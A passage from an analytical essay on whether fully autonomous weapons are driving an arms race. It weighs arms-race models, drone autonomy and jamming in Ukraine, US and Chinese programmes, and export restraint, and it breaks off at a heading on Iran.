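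New technology may also create more than one stable outcome through increasing returns to scale, where each further unit of effort yields more than the last. Smith reports that Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that weapons with such returns could allow both a high and a low stable level of arms, and that arms control might move rivals from the high level to the low one. Software partly fits this description, since the first working version costs far more than the next ten thousand copies. Brito and Intriligator also expected increasing returns to strengthen whoever already dominated a technology and push weaker opponents towards other methods, including terrorism.

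### Pressures towards autonomy without a rival's example

Drones bring further pressures toward autonomy, whether or not anyone else has fully adopted it. Jamming is the most immediate, because a piloted drone depends on a radio link. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes an officer in a Ukrainian jamming unit who compares the signal between a Russian drone and its operator to a song playing from a speaker. His unit can drown it out with a bigger speaker, or play a second rapper at the same speed so that the listener cannot separate the words. The unit can also pose as the operator and send false commands. Depending on their programming, some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can keep a drone that turns back hovering around one area until it runs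 out of fuel.

A drone that can steer itself doesn't need a link to its operator for the last part of its flight. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about such drones. According to its report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. An army would want that improvement even if its enemy had no autonomous drones.

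These gains came from partial autonomy, because Ukrainian soldiers still made the decisions to attack. They were also early results. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024 and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year. Jamming pushes an army toward full autonomy when it breaks the link before anyone has chosen a target, because the drone must then choose one itself or abandon the mission. Russia's V2U drone seems to choose its own targets. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that captured examples lack the communication parts an operator would need.

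Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy, by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that such drones make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. In this case jamming led the Guard to protect the link to a human operator rather than replace it. That may not last, since the analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that every advantage in this contest lasts only until the other side finds a countermeasure.

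A drone controlled by cable still needs a pilot, and pilots are scarce. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. An operator who steers by camera can fly only a few drones at once, and often just one. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS's interviewees described replacing soldiers with machines as necessary for the country's survival. This reason for automating has little to do with whether Russia's drones are autonomous.

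Automating the flying solves much of this problem, but at large scale, approving targets becomes a bottleneck too. Suppose a hundred self-flying drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, and a person needs thirty seconds to check one. That makes ten checks a minute, enough to occupy five people full-time. An army could easily hire five people, but ten thousand drones would require five hundred, all with working links, and commanders would be tempted to let the software decide.

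Defence leaves even less time for human approval. If a ship detects twenty drones two kilometres away, all flying towards it at 50 metres a second, they will arrive in 40 seconds. A crew member who approved each shot separately would have two seconds for each drone. The ship's gun therefore has to engage them automatically, as the Phalanx has done against missiles for decades. The crew has the same 40 seconds whether software or human pilots selected the ship as the target.

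Governments would have some reasons to build autonomous weapons even if no rival were building them. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues warn of an arms race and regard the worldwide spread of the weapons as inevitable. But they also find, in official statements and announced projects, that militaries want machines to take over direct combat in order to reduce casualties and fight more effectively.

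This limits what the first adopter can be blamed for. In Richardson's model, shortages of soldiers and the wish to avoid casualties belong in the motive terms, and they would remain even if every rival refrained from adopting autonomous weapons. Jamming is harder to classify. It is something an enemy does, but a country that fields no autonomous weapons can still push its opponent towards them by jamming the opponent's piloted drones. Smith describes lopsided races like this, such as the one between castle builders and makers of siege equipment. A promise to forgo autonomous weapons would not end a race driven by jamming unless it also covered jammers, which no army would give up.

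The first adopter still bears some responsibility. It shows others that the weapons work, and once it fields swarms too large for pilots to control, its neighbours need faster defences. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, add that the demonstration need not come from a great power. They think smaller wars probably speed up military competition in AI by showing what works and spreading it. They are confident about the direction of this effect but not its size.

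### Whether a race must end in war

Richardson thought that an unlimited build-up could lead to war, but he found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) modelled a missile war between two nuclear powers. They concluded that a race can lead to either war or peace, depending on the stocks at the start and the end, and that disarming can also lead to either. With large stocks on both sides, enough missiles survive a first strike to make retaliation certain. In their view, the Soviet-American build-up of the 1960s and 1970s reduced the chance of war.

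*Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), a reply by the sociologist Thomas Mayer, argued that Intriligator and Brito's reassuring conclusion rested on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack or be deterred from one. The conclusion also applies poorly to drones, because it concerns the number of weapons, while autonomy mostly changes their quality. Intriligator and Brito found that a race in quality can make a crisis less stable.

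The political scientist James Fearon noted in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) that the states in Richardson's standard model make no choices, and that those in the other standard model, the prisoner's dilemma, can neither accumulate weapons over time nor use them. In Fearon's own model, two equal states decide in each period whether to build one more unit and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender. The states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, and then they stop, without a war. Each state stops at 1 unit if an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender, at 2 if it needs twice as many, and at 11 if it needs only 10 percent more.

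Autonomy could raise the level at which states stop arming, by favouring attackers and by making sudden upgrades hard to see. In Fearon's model, states may even fight at the outset if arming to a safe level would cost too much, and this is more likely when attackers have the advantage. It is unclear whether autonomous drones favour attackers, since the same software can be used to guide a swarm or to shoot one down.

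### Telling reaction from parallel modernisation

It is hard to tell whether a country is reacting to a rival or modernising independently, which Smith calls an identification problem. Exponential growth in military budgets, which Richardson took as a sign of action and reaction, can also come from arms industries and bureaucracies inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas thought the history of individual weapons made the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

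Statistical tests have not given Richardson's model strong support. Researchers usually regress one country's military spending on its rival's earlier spending and check whether the coefficient on the rival's spending, the counterpart of Richardson's *k*, differs from zero. Smith reports only limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to show one from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both became openly nuclear powers. The estimates also change with how researchers measure spending and which other variables they include.

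The problem is worse for autonomous weapons because the race, if there is one, is young. Suppose the two identical rivals from earlier start with no weapons. After two units of time, each has 1.3 if the reaction strength is 0.5, 1.8 if it is 0.9, and 2.0 if it is 1. These levels are fairly similar, but the rivals will level off at 2 each at a strength of 0.5 and at 10 each at 0.9, and will never stop building at 1.

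To get better evidence, researchers would first need to know how many fully autonomous weapons each country has, when it authorised them, and how often its forces use them in fully autonomous mode. Armies keep most of this secret, and figures for drone purchases and AI budgets combine fully autonomous weapons with piloted and partially autonomous ones.

If a country unexpectedly revealed an autonomous weapon and its rival then sped up a programme beyond the existing trend, that would suggest the rival was reacting. Evidence that the rival had already approved and funded the faster schedule would count against this. Official explanations are weaker evidence, because generals who want funding have an incentive to cite an enemy threat.

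Researchers could also compare countries whose rivals have autonomous weapons with countries that have no serious rival but can buy the same chips, download the same vision software and watch the same war in Ukraine. If both groups adopt autonomy equally fast, cheap technology and shared lessons from the war explain most of the spread. If the countries without a serious rival lag well behind, rivalry probably matters, though researchers would have to separate its effect from that of jamming, which countries at war face and most others don't.

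If one major power verifiably stopped deploying fully autonomous weapons, its rivals' response would be the best evidence of whether they had been reacting to it. Their earlier build-up must have been partly a reaction if they then slowed down while the amount of jamming and the price of drones stayed the same. If they carried on at the same pace, restraint by that power alone would have achieved little.

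## Whether the major powers are racing

In one episode, a Chinese display of weapons may have sped up an American programme. The war in Ukraine provides many more signs of the two sides reacting to each other, and the evidence is better because each side can take the other's drones apart. But people still control most of these drones, and a race to build drones is not necessarily a race to build fully autonomous weapons.

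### American programmes

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in ships, missiles and soldiers, not to Chinese autonomous weapons. By the deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of the drones and boats. They included the Switchblade 600 and the Altius, whose makers both say a person chooses or approves the target. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, then took over the work.

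Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 added Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. In his memo, Hegseth also foresees AI agents doing everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. That phrase could cover a machine that attacks on its own or one that passes recommendations to an officer.

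The Pentagon requested over $13 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, the first with a separate section for them. Most of the money was for aircraft. The total includes vehicles that people steer remotely, so it is a poor measure of spending on weapons that choose their own targets.

Anduril's Fury, the best-known aircraft in this group, is a jet-powered drone that the Air Force wants to fly alongside piloted fighters as a "collaborative combat aircraft" (CCA). In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts for building such aircraft and, separately, for the software that will fly their missions (D'Urso, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). Anduril and General Atomics won the production contracts while three other firms were still competing over the autonomy system (Aviation Week, *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*, 2026), so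 the Air Force ordered the airframes before it had finished choosing the software.

*First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026) calls Anduril's Fury drone semi-autonomous. The Air Force says a human pilot will direct the drones and authorise their use of weapons, but outsiders cannot yet check how Fury will behave in combat. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by September Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working towards a demonstration in which the crewed and uncrewed aircraft operate as a team.

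It is less certain that the United States has used autonomous weapons in combat. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, mentions analysts who have noted their use in American attacks on Iran. The Phalanx and other defensive guns already meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the analysts may be right without describing anything new. The use of AI at headquarters in that war is better documented. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the Americans engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day, which he cited as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets.

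### China

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China displayed several kinds of uncrewed combat aircraft, some of them apparently drone wingmen, along with large underwater drones. It is also developing aircraft designed to release swarms of smaller drones in flight. One of these, a large drone called the Jiutian, first flew in December 2025.

None of this shows whether people or software would choose the targets. Spectators at a parade can see the aircraft but not their software, and some of the aircraft may have been models or early prototypes. State television is even weaker evidence. Hiebert describes a July 2025 broadcast of armed robot dogs in combat drills, and another broadcast that showed a computer rendering of an orbiting mothership that would launch drones and missiles.

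Purchase requests are better evidence, because the Chinese military writes them for suppliers rather than foreign audiences. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed thousands of requests issued since 2022. According to Hiebert, they found that the military was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space". The military evidently wants machines that can find and attack targets. It is still unknown whether it has fielded any, or whether an officer would have to approve their attacks.

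The Georgetown researchers suggest that part of China's motive is domestic. Xi Jinping has purged more than half of the military's top officers since 2022, and machines could partly make up for commanders the leadership does not trust. That motive would remain even if the United States cancelled all its drone orders.

### Russia

The evidence about Russia is much better, because Ukrainian investigators have Russian drones to examine. Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that one of these, the V2U, chooses its own targets. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone, has been examined more thoroughly. It struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians near a petrol station.

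Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. It describes a group of about six drones that had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. None of them was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the drones, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The minicomputer from the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

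The missing antenna is unusually strong evidence because without one, nobody could have steered these drones or approved an attack by radio after launch. With the Kargu-2 in Libya, the dispute was over which mode the operators had used. Operating without radio control does not make a drone fully autonomous, since an old cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator either. But the target-recognition code suggests that the drone selected targets itself.

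The drone's choice of target was limited. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out propane tanks by itself. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing three people who were not its intended target.

Whether this counts as full autonomy depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the drone only decided where to hit. If the target was a tank, the person specified a class of object and an area, and the drone chose which tank to hit. The CCW chair's reading excludes attacks whose planners have already identified a particular formation, but it is unclear whether that exclusion extends to a particular petrol station.

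*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts quoted by the New York Times believe the three deaths were the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes mainly from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed the reporters two similar drones, each containing an Nvidia module, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

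Accounts also differ on scale. On 3 July, three days before the strike, the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Flesh said that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale around Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Ukrainian officials described Russian tests running since May. Both could be right if the tests involved large waves of drones. In November AFP still reported that autonomous weapons were not in widespread use.

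### Ukraine

Ukraine may have been the first to use fully autonomous weapons. According to a June 2026 report, its forces tested drones in a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts the number at ten quadcopters and quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

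If this is accurate, it was a clearer case of full autonomy than the Zaporizhzhia strike, because the drones were searching an area for people to attack and nobody had chosen a target for them. It is also much less well documented. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and investigators have no wreckage or code to examine.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has confirmed more recent tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets on its own. Meduza reported in August 2026 that these attacks were not known to have killed anyone. Most Ukrainian drones still need a person to choose the target. So far, both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

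### The parade and the early start

The best candidate for a US reaction to China is Anduril's early start on producing Fury. The New York Times reported on 12 April 2026 that production had started three months ahead of schedule, and linked this to the drones China had shown in Beijing the previous September. Robotics Press' *US legislative failures are giving China a strategic edge, Anduril exec says* also reports the early start.

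The parade could explain why Anduril brought its Ohio factory's opening forward by three months, but not the programme or the funding request, because most of the decisions came earlier. Half a year is long enough for a company to change an opening date, and the Pentagon had reason to worry about aircraft similar to the ones it was still testing. But the Air Force had chosen Anduril and General Atomics to develop the drones in April 2024, and planned to decide on production in the 2026 budget year. Anduril announced the factory in January 2025. The Pentagon sent Congress its request for over $13 billion in June 2025, more than two months before the parade.

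The extra aircraft would also be few. Anduril says its line can deliver up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. Three months of production would yield about 37 aircraft at that rate, or about a dozen at the starting rate of 50 a year reported by Robotics Press. The first Fury built in Ohio left the line on 27 July.

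Anduril also had commercial reasons to hurry. It started production before the Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, while General Atomics was offering a rival aircraft. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that General Atomics was also manufacturing its drone, the FQ-42A, by the end of July. A company with a working factory to show has a better claim to a large order. Its executives also gain from describing China as ahead, whether or not they believe it. Internal documents from after September 2025 ordering a faster schedule because of the parade would be much stronger evidence than the sequence of dates.

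The influence may run in both directions. The XQ-58 Valkyrie, an American prototype of a drone wingman, first flew in 2019, and a Chinese company exhibited a similar-looking drone in 2021. If China was copying the Americans then, the aircraft in the parade were partly a response to an American idea, and Anduril's early start was a response to those aircraft. But the drones could also look alike simply because engineers who want a cheap jet to accompany a fighter tend to arrive at similar shapes.

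Governments can also react to weapons that do not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later described how these experts pressed for a sprint to build American ones. The United States built up its missile force in reaction to this belief, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles. Military parades could have a similar effect today.

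Even if the parade did speed up Fury, pilots are supposed to authorise the drone's attacks. The episode is modest evidence of a drone race between the United States and China, but it isn't evidence that either country decided to remove the human from attack decisions because the other had.

### Move and countermove in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine react to each other far more visibly. Some of the main steps are below, along with who or what chose the target in each case.

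| Date | Step | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | Russia begins using drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. Ukraine follows. | A pilot |
| **Mid-2024** | Ukraine reportedly tests ten "Terminator mode" drones near Chasiv Yar. | The drones, by a drone maker's account |
| **2025** | Russia's V2U appears. | Apparently the drone |
| **June 2025** | Flesh publishes wreckage of a Russian Shahed drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio link. | Possibly an operator |
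| **May to July 2026** | Russia sends Molniyas without antennas against Zaporizhzhia. | A person chose the site and the drone chose the object |
| **By August 2026** | Ukraine tests AI that selects targets in Crimea. | The drones, according to Fedorov |

The fibre-optic cable is the clearest example in this sequence of one side reacting to the other. It adds weight and can snag or break, so an army would have little reason to use it against an enemy without jammers. Russia used it to get around Ukrainian jamming, and Ukraine then adopted it because Russia was jamming too.

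Autonomy is harder to interpret, because jamming alone gives both armies a reason to want it. The Chasiv Yar test did not become public until June 2026, and by then, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing its own drones for a month, so it can't have been reacting to the news report. Russia could have learned of the test earlier from wreckage or surviving soldiers, but nobody has published evidence of that. In this war, jamming by one side may well have led the other to develop autonomous drones, but there is little evidence that either side developed them in response to the other's.

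Designs have moved both towards and away from human control. Litnarovych (2025) reported in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* that the Shahed in the table carried a radio modem that let operators in Russia steer it from up to 150 kilometres away. Earlier Shaheds mostly flew to coordinates set before launch, so Russia had added machine vision and human control to the drone at the same time. A year later it was building Molniyas with no link to an operator. Engineers on both sides seem to try whatever might get through enemy defences, and full autonomy is one option among several.

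*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government platform UNITED24 Media, presents the country's push for battlefield AI as a response to Russia. Ukraine has an obvious interest in presenting it that way, but because it has been invaded, its claim to be reacting is more credible than most countries'.

The weapons expert Amy McAuliffe considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within the next few years. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), she describes Russia and Ukraine as racing towards such drones, though both have so far mostly fielded semi-autonomous ones. Kempkey and colleagues call arms race dynamics in military AI "already observable" and describe a working network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share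 military knowledge. If they are right, China could be adopting autonomy because of what Russia has learned in Ukraine, and observers could mistake its purchases for a response to the United States.

### Is "arms race" the right name?

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) objects to the term "arms race". Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, two or more nations increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of competition with each other, not for domestic reasons. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected defence policies. By this definition, a state that modernises its forces with a rival in mind is not necessarily in an arms race.

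Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, which may reach 20 or 25. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions for an arms race, but he does not think they meet this one. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the budget and described the contest as an "adoption competition", won by the military whose organisation makes the best use of the technology.

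Wallace's test applies to total military spending, and the 2025 and 2026 budgets give a mixed answer:

- For 2026 the White House requested just over $1 trillion for national defence, about 13 percent more than in 2025, or roughly 10 percent after inflation. That is right at Wallace's threshold. But nearly all of the increase came from a one-off spending package, and the regular budget was flat.
- China announced increases of 7.2 percent for 2025 and about 7 percent for 2026. Both are above Wallace's normal range and below his range for a race. The official figures also leave out some military spending.
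- Russia planned to spend about a quarter more in 2025 than in 2024, which exceeds the threshold even after high inflation, and then slightly less in 2026. The cost of the war explains this without any race in autonomy.

By Wallace's definition, Scharre's conclusion that the United States and China are not in an arms race still held in 2026, though by a smaller margin than in 2021. American spending could soon grow fast enough to meet the definition. In January 2026 President Trump called for a 2027 defence budget of $1.5 trillion, about 50% more than the 2026 request. For the two countries to be in an arms race, China would have to accelerate its spending too.

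Spending on autonomy alone has grown faster, but the $5 billion of 2020 and the $13 billion requested for 2026 are not really comparable. The earlier figure covers AI research of all kinds, while the later one covers whole drones and boats, many with little AI in them. If the two were comparable, the increase would be about 17 percent a year before inflation. The $13 billion is only about 1.3 percent of the whole 2026 request.

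A deeper problem with using this test for autonomous weapons is that drones are cheap. Battleships and nuclear missiles were so expensive that a race to build them changed a country's whole budget. To raise a $900 billion budget by 10 percent through drones alone, the Pentagon would have to buy 1.8 million of them at $50,000 each. The entire $13 billion would have raised the budget by about 1.5 percent, even if all of it had been new money in a single year. Two countries could race intensely to put targeting software on drones they already own without Wallace's test detecting it.

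Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. He compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, citing a 2018 article by Michael Horowitz. Countries that industrialised early became much stronger militarily, but mostly because their whole economies grew. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the same objection and adds that declarations of an arms race are usually political rhetoric, often meant to increase spending. It also asks how anyone would measure who is ahead. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) likewise denies that the United States and China are in a race over AI in general.

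The comparison with electricity is a good argument against calling all competition in AI an arms race. It is weaker when applied to the Harpy or the Molniya, which are weapons that an inspector could count. Countries could race to acquire electric torpedoes even if none raced to acquire electricity. The 2015 open letter used the phrase "AI arms race" about weapons that select and engage targets.

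Scharre thinks the United States and China face a security dilemma, and he describes a possible "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, and both could end up with less control over their forces and no advantage. Scharre offers poison gas in the First World War as a precedent. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and both armies suffered more without either gaining much.

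The war in Ukraine already resembles this biological kind of race, which has little to do with how fast budgets grow. The record up to December 2026 supports a weaker claim about the United States and China, that each is building drones with the other in mind. One American production line may have opened a season early because of a Chinese parade. No public evidence establishes that either country has let its drones attack without human approval because the other did so. Such a decision might not show up in budgets or parades, however, and the reported Ukrainian test stayed out of the news for two years.

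## Whether restraint keeps the weapons from rogue states and armed groups

The signatories of the 2015 open letter hoped that a ban would also keep autonomous weapons from dictators, warlords and terrorists. Bogosian and other sceptics reply that people could assemble similar weapons from civilian drones and software, so a ban would bind only the governments willing to obey it. The best evidence on this disagreement is the spread of ordinary armed drones to many states and armed groups, although people piloted nearly all of them.

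### Kinds of restraint and routes to access

A state can show restraint by refusing to develop fully autonomous weapons, developing them without fielding them, fielding them without exporting them, or agreeing on a ban with other states. A government or armed group that wants the weapons can develop its own, buy them, copy or capture someone else's, or steal the software.

The table shows which routes each choice closes. "Closed" refers only to the weapons of the states that hold back, since other suppliers may still be willing to provide theirs.

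| Choice | Own development | Purchase | Copying or capture | Theft of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not developing** | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| **Developing but not fielding** | Open | Open, unless the state also refuses to export | Mostly closed | Open |
| **Fielding but not exporting** | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| **Joint ban on all three** | Open | Closed for all members' weapons | Closed for all members' weapons | Closed for all members' weapons |

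Rogue states and armed groups can try to develop the weapons themselves even if other states refrain. A state that never builds the weapons deprives others of a working example, which might slow them down.

Choosing not to field fully autonomous weapons may achieve less than it seems to, because autonomy depends largely on software. An enemy who captured a drone like Anduril's Altius might find the targeting software on board, even if the drone's owner had never let it attack unsupervised.

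Bogosian doubts that terrorists could make much use of stolen military software, because it tends to depend on specialised military hardware. Syrian insurgents, for example, never used the US Army's command software. But the software on the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. Few armed groups have experts as good as Ukraine's, but some have sponsors who do.

### A worked example

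As an invented example, suppose that over ten years an armed group has a 0.3 chance of developing a usable autonomous weapon, a 0.4 chance of buying one and a 0.2 chance of copying one, which here includes capture and stolen software. If these chances are independent, the group fails at all three with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, so it has about a 66% chance of getting a weapon.

Now suppose that the leading states hold back, and that this halves the chances of buying and copying. The group fails to get the weapon with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so it has about a 50% chance of getting it. If another supplier then restores the chance of buying to 0.4, that chance rises to 62%, which undoes three quarters of the reduction that restraint achieved.

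The result depends heavily on the group's chance of doing the work itself. If civilian technology raised that chance from 0.3 to 0.9, the group would get the weapon 95% of the time without restraint and 93% of the time with it. Restraint would then make little difference, however faithfully the leading states kept to it.

Restraint can also delay the group. If its chance of success is the same every year, its chance of having the weapon reaches one half after a little over six years without restraint and after about ten years with it. With the extra supplier, this takes about seven years. A four-year delay could matter a lot if defences against drones improved in the meantime.

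The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. A refusal to sell can push a customer to develop its own weapons, and that customer may later sell them to others.

### Where the weapons would come from

Supporters of a ban think that if major powers develop fully autonomous weapons, others will find them easier to obtain. Designing a dependable weapon and building the factories is expensive, but each further copy is cheap. Arms makers also sell abroad, and some of their weapons reach people they never meant to supply. In the comments under *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre cited the drones that China and Turkey have exported to conflict regions, and weapons that passed from Syria to Hezbollah. He thinks a smaller state is more likely than a terrorist group acting alone to make or buy weapons capable of killing thousands.

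Sceptics answer that the components that are hardest to make are already sold commercially. Russia obtained Nvidia minicomputers for its Molniya drones, although Western governments have tried for years to keep such electronics out of Russian weapons. According to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*, many governments resist binding rules partly because they expect increasingly capable armed groups to ignore them.

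Software that recognises a truck is easy to find, but making it dependable enough for an army that must protect its own troops and obey the laws of war is much harder. Armies also have reason to keep the results of that work to themselves. A group that doesn't mind killing bystanders can skip that work, so restraint by careful governments may do least to stop the most reckless users.

### Armed drones and American export limits

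American policy on armed drones is close to a test of export restraint. In 1987 several governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers anything that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. The largest armed drones fall into that category, so for years the United States rarely sold them.

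Armed drones spread slowly at first. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* found that, apart from the United States, only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had produced advanced models. France and Italy could buy only unarmed versions of the American Reaper, and a Russian prototype had crashed and burned on take-off in January 2010.

China then began selling armed drones. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted three countries that had them before 2011: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Another 18 acquired them between 2011 and 2019. According to the full text, republished in the magazine Majalla, 11 of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies at the time. Over the same period, the United States sold armed drones only to France.

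Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) also tested this pattern statistically in *Who's prone to drone?*, using data from 1994 to 2019. Before 2011, a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it obtained armed drones. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market. Security threats such as terrorism also drove the spread, and countries that wanted status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

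The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied armed drones in the Middle East. It found that Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised that American drones performed better, but bought Chinese ones because these arrived quickly, cost less and let them avoid American restrictions. Chinese crews often flew the first missions and taught the buyers to use the drones however they wanted.

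According to The Diplomat's *Droning On* (2022), Jordan bought Chinese CH-4B drones in 2016, regretted it and tried to resell them. The American refusal to sell therefore left Jordan with somewhat worse drones, but did not keep it from having armed ones.

Limits on sales also helped make Turkey a supplier. RUSI found that the country developed its own armed drones partly to escape the conditions that foreign sellers imposed, and Turkish drones later helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia. Countries that buy drones can also begin producing them, and another RUSI analysis describes new factories in Pakistan and Saudi Arabia for assembling Chinese drones.

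By refusing to sell drones, the United States gave up some influence over how other countries used theirs. It attaches conditions to its sales and can enforce them by withholding spare parts and ammunition. China attaches no such conditions, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). The article recommended managing the spread of drones because nobody could stop it any longer. This influence might be weaker with autonomous weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, since they need few spare parts, but control over software updates might replace it.

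The United States tried joint restraint in 2016, when the Obama administration proposed common standards for drone exports and 53 countries supported the idea. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* reports that the talks produced nothing and that China never joined them. In July 2020 the Trump administration loosened US export limits by reinterpreting the 1987 rules so that drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour no longer fell into the strictest category. It soon told Congress that it had approved sales to Taiwan and the UAE.

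This history fits the case in the worked example where another supplier restores the chance of buying. It still offers supporters of a ban some encouragement. The number of owners stayed very low while only a few countries could make armed drones and none sold them freely, and the rapid spread began when a supplier outside the regime entered the market. But the technology was also maturing during those years, and more countries wanted it. China's sales explain at most 11 of the 18 new owners, and some of those 11 would probably have built drones themselves or found another seller.

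This may not apply to rogue states and autonomous weapons, for two reasons. First, the countries that turned to China were mostly American partners with money to spend, and a poor or isolated government might find fewer sellers. Second, the drones were large aircraft that China sold in small numbers. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites an estimate that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in a decade. Ukraine built about that many drones every hour in 2024, nearly all of them far smaller. The strictest export rules would never have applied to a drone that carries a few kilograms, because their threshold is 500 kilograms.

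### Iran as a supplier

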